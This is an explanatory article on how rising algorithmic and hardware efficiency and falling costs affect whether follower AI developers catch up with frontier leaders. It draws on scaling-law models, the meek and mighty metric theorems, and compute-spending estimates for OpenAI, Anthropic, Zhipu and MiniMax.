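# Algorithmic efficiency and falling costs as forces that spread frontier AI capability

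## What falling costs do for leaders and for followers

Algorithmic efficiency, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It has risen quickly for more than a decade, while computer chips have come to do more work per dollar. As a result, the cost of building an AI system of any fixed ability keeps falling. A small firm or a university group can afford a system that only a large company could afford some years earlier.

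A large company also gains from these improvements, because it can spend as much as before and get a better system. Researchers therefore disagree about whether falling costs will bring many developers close to the best or leave a few rich ones well ahead.

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. Companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the *public frontier*, the highest capability of any released model, can be somewhat lower. A *leader* is a developer at the frontier, a *follower* is one that reaches the same capability later, and the *lag* is the time between the two.

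### Training, weights and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. To train a model, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the network, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe two main stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, with less computation and much more human labour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

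All this calculation is usually called *compute*, and researchers count it in operations (single arithmetic steps) or hours of chip time. Training uses compute, and so does every run of the finished model to answer a question or write a program, which is called *inference*. Some recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems and more expensive to run.

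A trained model's weights are a large file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish the file, making the model *open-weight*, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. Anyone with the weights can also adapt them with a short round of further training on new data, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

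It would be odd to count ten companies as having reached the frontier if their products all descend from one published model. A *lineage* is a series of models that one developer trains from scratch, and an adapted model belongs to the lineage it came from. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, makes lineages a little harder to separate. A developer can train its own weights from scratch and still rely heavily on a competitor's work.

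### Effective compute

How far a training budget goes depends on how much money there is, how many operations a dollar buys, and how much the developer's methods get out of each operation. Multiplying the three gives *effective compute*:

effective compute = spending × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is measured in dollars and hardware efficiency in operations per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is a number with no units that compares current methods with those of a reference year. It equals 2 if current methods need half the compute to get the same result.

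Suppose a developer spends $10 million on compute at 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the figure Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. That buys 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic efficiency is 1 in the reference year, so effective compute is also 10²⁴. Now suppose chips improve so that a dollar buys 50% more operations, and methods improve so that the same result takes half the compute. The same $10 million then buys 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which do the work of 3 × 10²⁴ in the reference year, so overall efficiency has tripled.

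The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because better training data also cuts the compute that a given result requires, and the usual measurements cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, raises the possibility that data accounts for most of the measured gain.

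In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a software improvement applies to every chip already in use, while a hardware improvement applies only to new chips. A company with a large stock of chips thus gets the full benefit of a better training method as soon as it adopts one, but must buy new chips to benefit from better hardware. Software also seems to improve faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives rough annual rates of 1.3-fold for hardware and 3-fold for algorithms, or about 3.9-fold together. At the combined rate, efficiency triples in around ten months.

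### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of who gains from this. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, and the budget yields a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for hardware price performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. Together they define a curve of performance against spending, which rises as spending increases. Better chips change f_h, better algorithms change f_a, and either change moves the curve.

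Falling costs shift the curve that relates spending to performance, which has two effects. A given level of performance requires less spending, so more developers can afford it. This is the *access effect*. A given level of spending also buys more performance, for the richest developer as much as for anyone else. This is the *performance effect*. Because both result from the same shift, the access effect can't occur without the performance effect.

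The two effects come from earlier work on data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI systems could learn from fewer examples. They concluded that many people were only partly right to expect this to help firms with little data compete against firms with a lot of it, because the data-rich firms would improve too and often had more to gain. For example, a recommendation system that raises user engagement by 5% is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to a small one.

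*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, opens with a price history that illustrates the access effect. Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The same figures also illustrate the performance effect. Someone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could pay for 200 times the training that 93% accuracy required, although accuracy could rise by at most seven percentage points.

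In this model, performance means something directly measurable, such as the error rate on a test, while capability means what the system can do in the world, such as fixing a bug in a program. Performance tends to improve smoothly, but a capability may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

### A developer with $10 million and a developer with $1 billion

Suppose two developers pay the same price for compute and use the same methods, but one spends $10 million on training and the other $1 billion. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, they have 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. (Pilz and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, as the first model whose training passed 10²⁵.) Suppose also that capability X requires 2 × 10²⁴ effective operations and a more advanced capability, Y, requires 2 × 10²⁶. At first only the large developer has X, and neither has Y. If efficiency then triples,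 the small developer gains X and the large one gains Y.

| | $10 million developer | $1 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute before | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute after | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Newly reaches | X, which the large developer already had | Y, which nobody had |
| Cost of that capability before | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of that capability after | about $7 million | about $670 million |

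The improvement lets the small developer do something it couldn't do before and the large one do something no developer could. But the large one still has 100 times as much effective compute as the small one, because the factor of three applies to both. Any improvement that everyone shares equally leaves the ratio between developers' effective compute unchanged.

The small developer will get to Y eventually, if costs keep falling. When both budgets stay fixed, the wait follows from the arithmetic:

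lag in years = ln(ratio of spending) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency)

If a leader spends a hundred times as much as a follower and efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year, the follower lags by about 3.4 years. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the lag would be two years. Faster progress therefore shortens the lag but doesn't change who arrives first. Heim and Pilz call the interval before many others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period", and they see it as the time governments and leading companies have to prepare for any dangers the capability brings.

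By the same formula, a developer that relies only on its own budget and on shared improvements must spend about half as much as the leader to stay within six months of it, and about a quarter as much to stay within a year. Very few organisations could do that. The access effect lets more and more developers reach any fixed level of capability, but the frontier keeps advancing, so the number of developers at last year's level can grow while very few are near this year's.

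Real followers seem to lag less than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that many Chinese and open-model companies have roughly a tenth of the compute of the leading American ones, which by the formula would leave them about 20 months behind. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, put the lag of the best open-weight models at about six months. The comparison is loose, since the tenfold figure describes whole compute budgets and a follower can concentrate its budget on fewer things. Still, such a large discrepancy suggests that costs fall faster than the rough rates above, or that followers have help the formula leaves out.

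### Where the simple model breaks down

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes every developer's spending stays constant, all developers have equal access to efficiency improvements, and nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. None of these assumptions is true, and some of the real differences favour leaders while others favour followers.

Spending has grown sharply, especially among leaders. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. The $1 billion developer in the example is no longer especially rich. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of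 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals cover much more than a single training run, but they show roughly how quickly the ratio can widen when one developer's budget stays flat.

Access to improvements is also unequal. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 four years later. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do. Epoch AI also stresses that some methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In the example, the small developer might then still gain a factor of three while the large one gained a factor of five, and the ratio between them would grow.

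The assumption that developers can use only their own models, however, understates what followers can do. A follower can download published weights, pay for access to a leader's model, train on its outputs, or, in the worst case, steal the model itself. Each of these methods gives the follower capabilities it could not have afforded to develop.

The gap in usefulness between leaders and followers may change even when the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. On some tasks, performance can only improve so far. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader can hardly improve on them and everyone else has had time to catch up. In other fields a slight advantage is worth a great deal. A trading program that is marginally faster than its rivals, for example, can take most of the profit. Tucker and colleagues point out that some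 products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until they reach a certain standard. If an improvement brings only two or three firms up to that standard, falling costs will make the market more concentrated, at least for a while.

### Who holds the frontier, and how many stay near it

Falling costs thus raise two questions. The first is whether the frontier stays with the same few developers or changes hands. The second is how many developers are *near-frontier*, meaning within a stated number of months of the public frontier. The answers can vary independently. For example, a single company could hold the frontier for a decade with twenty others six months behind it, or with no other developer less than three years behind.

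Analysts hold broadly three views on whether followers will catch up with leaders. Gundlach and colleagues expect that they will. They argue that each further multiplication of compute buys a smaller improvement, so even a company whose budget grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage. Epoch AI expects the biggest spenders to stay ahead, because most ways of saving compute are also open to rich developers and probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much of it. Lambert, a researcher who builds open models himself, expects a few developers to lead and many to follow closely, with the best closed models opening up new uses and open models reproducing them some months later. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a similar pattern as a cycle, in which one laboratory jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes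 until the next jump. Epoch AI and Lambert could both be right, since Epoch AI is mostly concerned with who holds the frontier and Lambert with how closely the rest can follow. The view of Gundlach and colleagues is harder to reconcile with either, because if they are right, the lead eventually stops mattering much.

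## The case that followers will catch up

Gundlach and colleagues expect followers to catch up, based on a small mathematical model. In 2026 several economists and analysts reached a similar conclusion by looking at how companies buy and sell AI.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.3.

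Loss falls with training compute along a fairly regular curve. Gundlach and colleagues use the Chinchilla scaling law, which other researchers fitted to training runs of many sizes in 2022:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀, with A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7

Here C is compute in operations, A sets the scale, and α determines how quickly the loss falls. L₀ is a floor of 1.7, which the loss wouldn't go below even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the excess above the floor takes almost 90 times as much compute.

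Suppose a leader and a follower both start with a training budget of $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ operations. The follower spends $1,000 on every later model too, while the leader's budget grows exponentially. The gap between their losses after *t* years is

ΔL(t) = A × [(g_h × g_alg)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_h × g_alg × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

The starting compute, C₀, is 10²⁰ operations. For both developers, hardware efficiency grows by a factor of g_h = 1.4 a year and algorithmic efficiency by g_alg = 2.8. Only the leader's spending grows, by a factor of g_i = 3.57 a year. Gundlach and colleagues get 3.57 by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in deep learning compute between 2010 and 2022 by the 1.4 that came from better chips. The floor, L₀, cancels because it is the same for both developers.

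With these values the follower's excess loss falls by about 19% a year and the leader's by about 34%. The leader pulls ahead quickly, but it also uses up most of the possible improvement quickly, and after that the follower has more left to gain.

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
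| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The peak comes where the derivative of the gap is zero:

t_peak = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_alg)] ÷ (α × ln g_i) ≈ 3.3 years

This formula does not include C₀, so the wait is the same for any starting budget, counted from the year when that budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. For $1,000, that year was about 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the advantage of the biggest spenders should have peaked in the early to mid 2020s. The date is sensitive to α, and with an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after roughly a decade.

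A follower can "catch up" in this sense while falling further behind in time. After ten years its loss equals the leader's from shortly after year five, so it is nearly five years behind, and the lag grows by almost half a year every year. Gundlach and colleagues claim only that five years' progress will eventually make little difference. The table would not reassure someone who cares about being first.

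Because loss is an abstract quantity, Gundlach and colleagues convert the gap in loss between two models into the number of tokens an ideal observer would have to read to tell, with 95% confidence, which one predicts text better. That number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens at the gap's peak, 30 after ten years and about 80 after fifteen. The rising count supports their argument, but even after fifteen years an ideal observer would need only a paragraph. They note that real readers would need many more tokens, and a specialised text would reveal the better model sooner.

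They also convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The score follows an S-shaped curve, so both models do badly at first, then the leader is far ahead, and finally both approach the maximum. The leader's advantage lasts longer if a task needs several correct answers in a row.

### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most people who use AI never train a model, and for them the argument is stronger. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can pay a fixed amount per token of output. They assume that inference gets ninefold cheaper each year, the slowest of several estimates. When costs fall tenfold, the user can run a model ten times larger, which under the Chinchilla law is one trained with about 100 times the compute. The gap therefore closes much sooner than it does for someone training on a fixed budget, and it closes completely once the user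 can afford to run the best model.

Their evidence is mixed. On a harder version of MMLU, the scores of the best model overall and the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens converged quickly. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. The data are sparse, as they acknowledge, and it is hard to know whether a cheap model did well because of falling costs or because its developer had distilled a stronger one.

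A more basic limit is that the curve describes learning to predict a fixed body of human writing. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether it holds when models learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or from data that other models produce, because such training changes what a model learns. This uncertainty matters more now than when they wrote. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and got the improvement from post-training. He takes this as proof that pre-training scale no longer protects leaders. It could equally mean that leaders can now spend their money on post-training, where the loss curve may not apply.

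Still, if the convergence holds, regulators would have only a limited time in which rules can target a few large organisations. Gundlach and colleagues call this a "governance window", which is much like Heim and Pilz's critical period. Lynch, one of Gundlach's co-authors, told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

### Models as a commodity

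The commercial version of the catch-up view is that AI models are becoming commodities, meaning that their sellers are interchangeable and buyers choose on price. People who hold this view mostly care about profits, but their argument depends on competitors staying close enough for customers to switch.

*Ways to think about token pricing*, by the technology analyst Evans, makes the fullest case that followers will catch up. The leading developers, he observes, use mostly the same science and data and get mostly the same results. Nobody has found a network effect, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, as happened with Windows and Facebook. In an earlier essay, *How will OpenAI compete?*, he counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent frontier models and knew of no way for one of them to gain a lead the rest could never match. Companies can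 fall behind and return, and by his account Meta and xAI both went from nowhere to the leaderboards within six months. He says every outcome other than a commodity market requires something to change, though he does not say a commodity market is certain.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur analyze inference prices with the Bertrand model, in which firms selling identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. They think inference fits it unusually well. Buyers can compare AI models on hundreds of public tests, the leading developers have similar costs because knowledge spreads fast, and software that routes requests to any provider makes switching very easy.

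Open-weight models also limit what closed providers can charge. If the leading companies raised prices together, customers could switch to a slightly worse but far cheaper model. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture*, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens in May 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a believable alternative limits prices even when it has no market share.

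Much of what happened in autumn 2026 fits this account. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that, on a single day in September, OpenAI released models that halved costs for its top business customers and Anthropic released one that it said cost about 40% less to run than its predecessor. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) noted that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measured a fall in market concentration over a longer period. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, dropped from 4,558 to 2,086, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The market shares are estimates because there are no public data on transaction volumes.

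Other evidence counts against it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also finds that flagship models which reason at length keep a large price premium, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers that switching costs are substantial because many users still pay several times the price of an open model. The latter study also examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that reached frontier-level capability. Its developer priced it accordingly, and it had no clear economic advantage over closed frontier models after adjusting for speed and token consumption. The largest falls in share price after its release were among other Chinese developers, which suggests that a follower that catches up doesn't necessarily hurt the leader most.

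Low prices also don't imply many developers. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that at a 5% net margin, it would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that investors may put into AI infrastructure over five years. A market with margins that thin could end up with very few sellers. Evans himself cites chip-making, where the cost of a leading factory doubled every four years and the number of firms at the cutting edge fell from dozens to one, TSMC. So the commodity argument is good evidence that a leader will have close rivals as long as several firms can pay for frontier training. It is much weaker evidence that a firm with a tenth of the money can join them.

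Leading AI developers may have to stop accelerating, which would help smaller ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the leaders with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put everything it earned from scanners into staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980. They argue that AI companies are in the same race and that others will catch up when growth slows.

### Meek and mighty metrics

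Loss has a floor, so two models that keep improving must end up with similar losses. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines measures that have no such limit. Its co-authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, who proposed the original argument and are now correcting it.

They start from a metric P(C), a function that gives performance for each amount of training compute C. It must be smooth (differentiable) and must never fall as compute rises. Such a metric is *meek* if, for every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting compute C₀ > 0,

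lim (t → ∞) [P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)] = 0

The follower's effective compute grows by the factor *a*, from better hardware and algorithms alone. The leader's grows by a larger factor, *b*, which also includes rising investment. On a meek metric, the performance gap vanishes in the long run, however much faster the leader's compute grows. On any other metric of this kind, called *mighty*, the gap may widen forever or settle at a constant size, but it never closes.

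The first theorem is that every metric with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so their scores rise towards the same ceiling and the gap between them approaches zero. This applies to scores out of 100, and the original result about loss also follows, because the negative of loss can't rise above −L₀.

Metrics without a ceiling need a finer test. Provided that performance behaves regularly for large C (its derivative with respect to log log C must eventually only rise or only fall), the metric is meek if and only if

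lim (C → ∞) P(C) ÷ log log C = 0

For the gap to close, performance must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t × log b + log C₀ and t × log a + log C₀, and the difference between them grows every year. After a second logarithm, the difference approaches a constant, log(log b ÷ log a), which is about 0.66 with the growth rates from the Meek Models paper. So if performance grows as log log C, the gap levels off but doesn't close.

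Raising compute C a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, increases log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09. Each squaring of compute adds the same amount to log log C. Almost any useful measure without a ceiling grows faster than this, so in practice the question is whether the measure has a ceiling.

### Two engineers

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same AI coding tools. The first has to check the work every few hours, so she wants the model to succeed as often as possible on tasks of that length, and its success rate can't exceed 100%. The second wants to hand over the longest task the model will complete with a tolerable failure rate, and there is no limit to how long a task can be.

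They tie the example to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can finish, measured by the time a person needs to do it. In the data they use, the task length at which models succeed half the time doubled about every seven months. A developer with a fixed budget would follow the same path at about 0.55 times the speed. The figures below are calculated from their published constants, with leader and follower both starting at GPT-4's level in March 2023.

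| | Start of 2028 | Start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four-hour tasks, leader | 85% | over 99% |
| Success on four-hour tasks, follower | 38% | 91% |
| Longest task at 50% success, leader | 30 hours | 11,000 hours |
| Longest task at 50% success, follower | 2 hours | 59 hours |

Fogelson and colleagues call such curves stylised estimates, so the 11,000-hour figure is too uncertain to plan around, but the pattern is still informative. The gap shrinks from 47 percentage points to about 9 for the first engineer, while it grows from a factor of 13 to a factor of about 190 for the second.

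A simple calculation shows how one model can produce both results. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each step with probability ε. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 ÷ ε, so a model that fails 1% of steps can complete 69 and one that fails 0.1% can complete 693. On a ten-step task, those models succeed 90% and 99% of the time. If both then cut their errors tenfold, their success rates rise to 99% and 99.9%, a gain hardly worth paying for, while their task lengths rise to 693 and 6,931 steps. Task length is roughly proportional to the inverse of the error rate, so it can grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

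### Which capabilities have a ceiling

Whether a leader's extra compute is useful can depend on what people want from a skill. Chess is a clear example. Chess programs can probably keep improving for a very long time, and the stronger program keeps its advantage over other programs. But a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so anyone who only needs to beat a human has no use for the extra compute.

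In many ordinary uses of AI, a better model adds only a limited benefit. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe a tax authority that wants to flag suspected fraud. A better model would find somewhat more of it, but each decision must still be legally justified and open to appeal, which takes people and procedures. Opinions differ on programming, by far the biggest commercial use so far. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel cites many reports that open-weight models, combined with well-designed software, approach the usefulness of the closed frontier models of late 2025 and run on modest consumer hardware. He suspects that for some tasks the past year's progress at the frontier has mainly let users be lazier. That is probably true for some engineers, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to delegate a month of work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that coding may be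 an exception to their argument.

Some dangerous capabilities also have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, or reproduce a known software vulnerability, most of the harm is possible and a better model adds less. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget developers may eventually cross many such thresholds. Other forms of misuse can grow with no obvious limit, for example in how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast an attack adapts to its defenders. Their danger depends on the balance between attack and defence, which the theorems can't determine.

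Contests are different again, because their rewards depend on rank. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it however small its lead. The biggest spender can therefore win every time, even if the skill being tested has an upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues exclude contests from their framework because the payoff depends on several developers' capabilities at once.

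Despite this objection, the catch-up view holds up well for capabilities with a ceiling or a threshold. If leaders keep some discoveries secret, followers improve more slowly but still reach such capabilities, unless shared progress stops altogether. If new methods work better at large scale, the effect is the same as that of a faster-growing budget, which the theorem already allows for. Chip export restrictions would delay a rival but not prevent it from catching up. None of this determines how soon followers catch up. On a bounded metric, the gap usually widens before it narrows, and in the METR example it is widest around 2028.

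For capabilities without a ceiling, money can buy a lasting lead as long as the leader's budget keeps growing faster than the follower's. That might not last, because, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, revenue has to keep justifying the expense. If the leader's spending levelled off, the follower would still have less compute, but the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's would stop growing, and so would the ratio between the lengths of task their models could handle.

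## The case that the biggest spenders will stay ahead

Until now, the largest AI budgets have grown faster than everyone else's. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubts that followers could compensate by using their compute more efficiently. A more efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the follower much more than the leader, since an equal improvement leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

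Ho calls the two sides "compute-rich" and "compute-poor". The compute-poor are mostly Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models, and many companies are both.

### How large the gap is

The factor of ten comes from company accounts for 2025. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute that year, with $4.1 billion going to research and training and the rest to inference. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $180 million on compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and Zhipu spent $192 million in the first half. At that pace, they would have spent about $620 million together over the full year, about an eleventh of Anthropic's total. Anthropic would have spent about 18 times as much as Zhipu and 28 times as much as MiniMax.

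The leaders have since increased their spending faster than the two followers, Zhipu and MiniMax. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. The half-year results in *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, imply that total spending rose in a year by about 50% at Zhipu and 2.4-fold at MiniMax. These totals are revenue plus adjusted losses, which roughly equals everything the two companies spent, including salaries. The figures below for OpenAI and for Anthropic's first half of 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which relies partly on press reports.

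| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $16 billion on compute | about $50 billion on compute (planned) |
| Anthropic | $6.8 billion on compute | about $9 billion on compute in the first half, $9.9 billion in the third quarter |
| Zhipu | $192 million on compute in the first half | about $435 million on everything in the first half |
| MiniMax | $180 million on compute in three quarters | about $410 million on everything in the first half |

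In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute alone as the two Chinese companies spent on everything. Compute made up around 60% of the Chinese companies' expenses in 2025. If that share held, the gap in compute spending had grown to about eighteenfold.

Zhipu and MiniMax are small next to Alibaba and ByteDance, though, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much compute the latter two companies' AI laboratories use. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at 15–20% of the American level, a five- to sevenfold gap. American limits on chip exports and scarce capital both contribute to it. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026).

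Smaller differences in compute don't determine which developer leads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates developers' compute at the end of 2025 in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million, with wide margins of error. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet by May 2026 Epoch AI ranked the two companies as the leaders in AI coding agents, ahead of Google DeepMind. A developer with half the leader's compute can evidently compete for first place, but Ho's argument is about developers with a tenth of it.

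### Inventing, copying and distilling

Ho examines three ways a developer with less compute than its rivals might make up the difference. It could invent better methods faster than they do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models.

A shortage of chips gives developers a good reason to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devised a form of attention, the calculation by which a model relates each word of a text to the others, that needs less computation. In an interview for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke says that Chinese developers cut the complexity of such calculations tenfold because they couldn't simply add chips. Trying an untested method also risks less in a small training run than in a huge one.

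But a developer needs compute to find out whether an idea works. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax spent $141 million and Zhipu $216 million on research compute over comparable periods. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Ho puts the salary of a junior researcher at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. He points out that modern language models, the scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and he thinks richer developers probably have the advantage in inventing new methods.

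He objects that copying works in both directions. Followers reproduce leaders' methods, sometimes within months, but leaders also read what followers publish, and researchers move both ways. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would move on in that time. If copying let followers skip most of the exploration, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu found a share of about 23% at MiniMax, which is consistent with this, but only 12% at Zhipu, hardly more than OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle whether copying saves followers that much exploration.

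Distillation favours followers more clearly, because a developer gains most from a model that is stronger than its own. It also takes little data. Around 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, which Ho estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar practices. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

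It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. When researchers distilled R1 into Qwen2.5, a family of smaller Chinese models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but several hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that a distilled model can excel at one test without being as good in general. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on other models' outputs, beat the best open models of its size across several tests with a sixth of the tokens. Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's saving in that case, because other improvements contributed too. Smaller distilled models do worse: R1 solved about 80% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, while a distilled model nearly as large solved 73% and one with 1.5 billion parameters only 29%. The best reasoning models also seem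 to need much trial and error of their own, which a follower has to pay for. Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

That guess fits the lags that analysts observe. A tenfold gap implies a 20-month lag, which would shrink to about 11 months if distillation narrowed the gap by a factor of three, and to about six months if the factor were five. Lambert put the best open-weight models about six months behind.

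Ho concludes that the three routes together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage, though he doesn't rule it out and says his evidence is limited. His argument is weakened by the fact that gains from different routes multiply. If distillation gave followers a fourfold advantage, they would need only another factor of 2.5 from elsewhere. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his judgement that copying helps leaders and followers about equally. That is probably right for published methods, but it is more doubtful for methods that leaders keep secret, since followers have more to learn from leaders than leaders have to learn from followers. If he is wrong, the three-month delay would still keep followers from drawing level, but they could end up very close.

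### Why cheaper training can raise spending

In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI argued that leading AI developers would spend more on training as it got cheaper. After DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, many commentators had predicted that the leaders would spend less, which would narrow their lead.

Falling costs can raise total spending if people respond by buying much more. Economists call this the rebound effect, and the extreme case, where use of a resource rises although each task needs less of it, the Jevons paradox. How strong it is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which buyers increase their use of AI relative to other things when its relative price falls by 1%. Suppose a firm spends $10 on AI for every $100 it spends on other inputs, and the price of AI falls to a quarter:

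- Elasticity 0.5: the firm uses 4^0.5 = 2 times as much AI, and spends $5.
- Elasticity 1.5: the firm uses 4^1.5 = 8 times as much AI, and spends $20.

Above an elasticity of one, cheaper AI takes a larger share of spending, and below one it takes a smaller share. (The quantities are relative to the firm's other inputs, which the example holds constant.)

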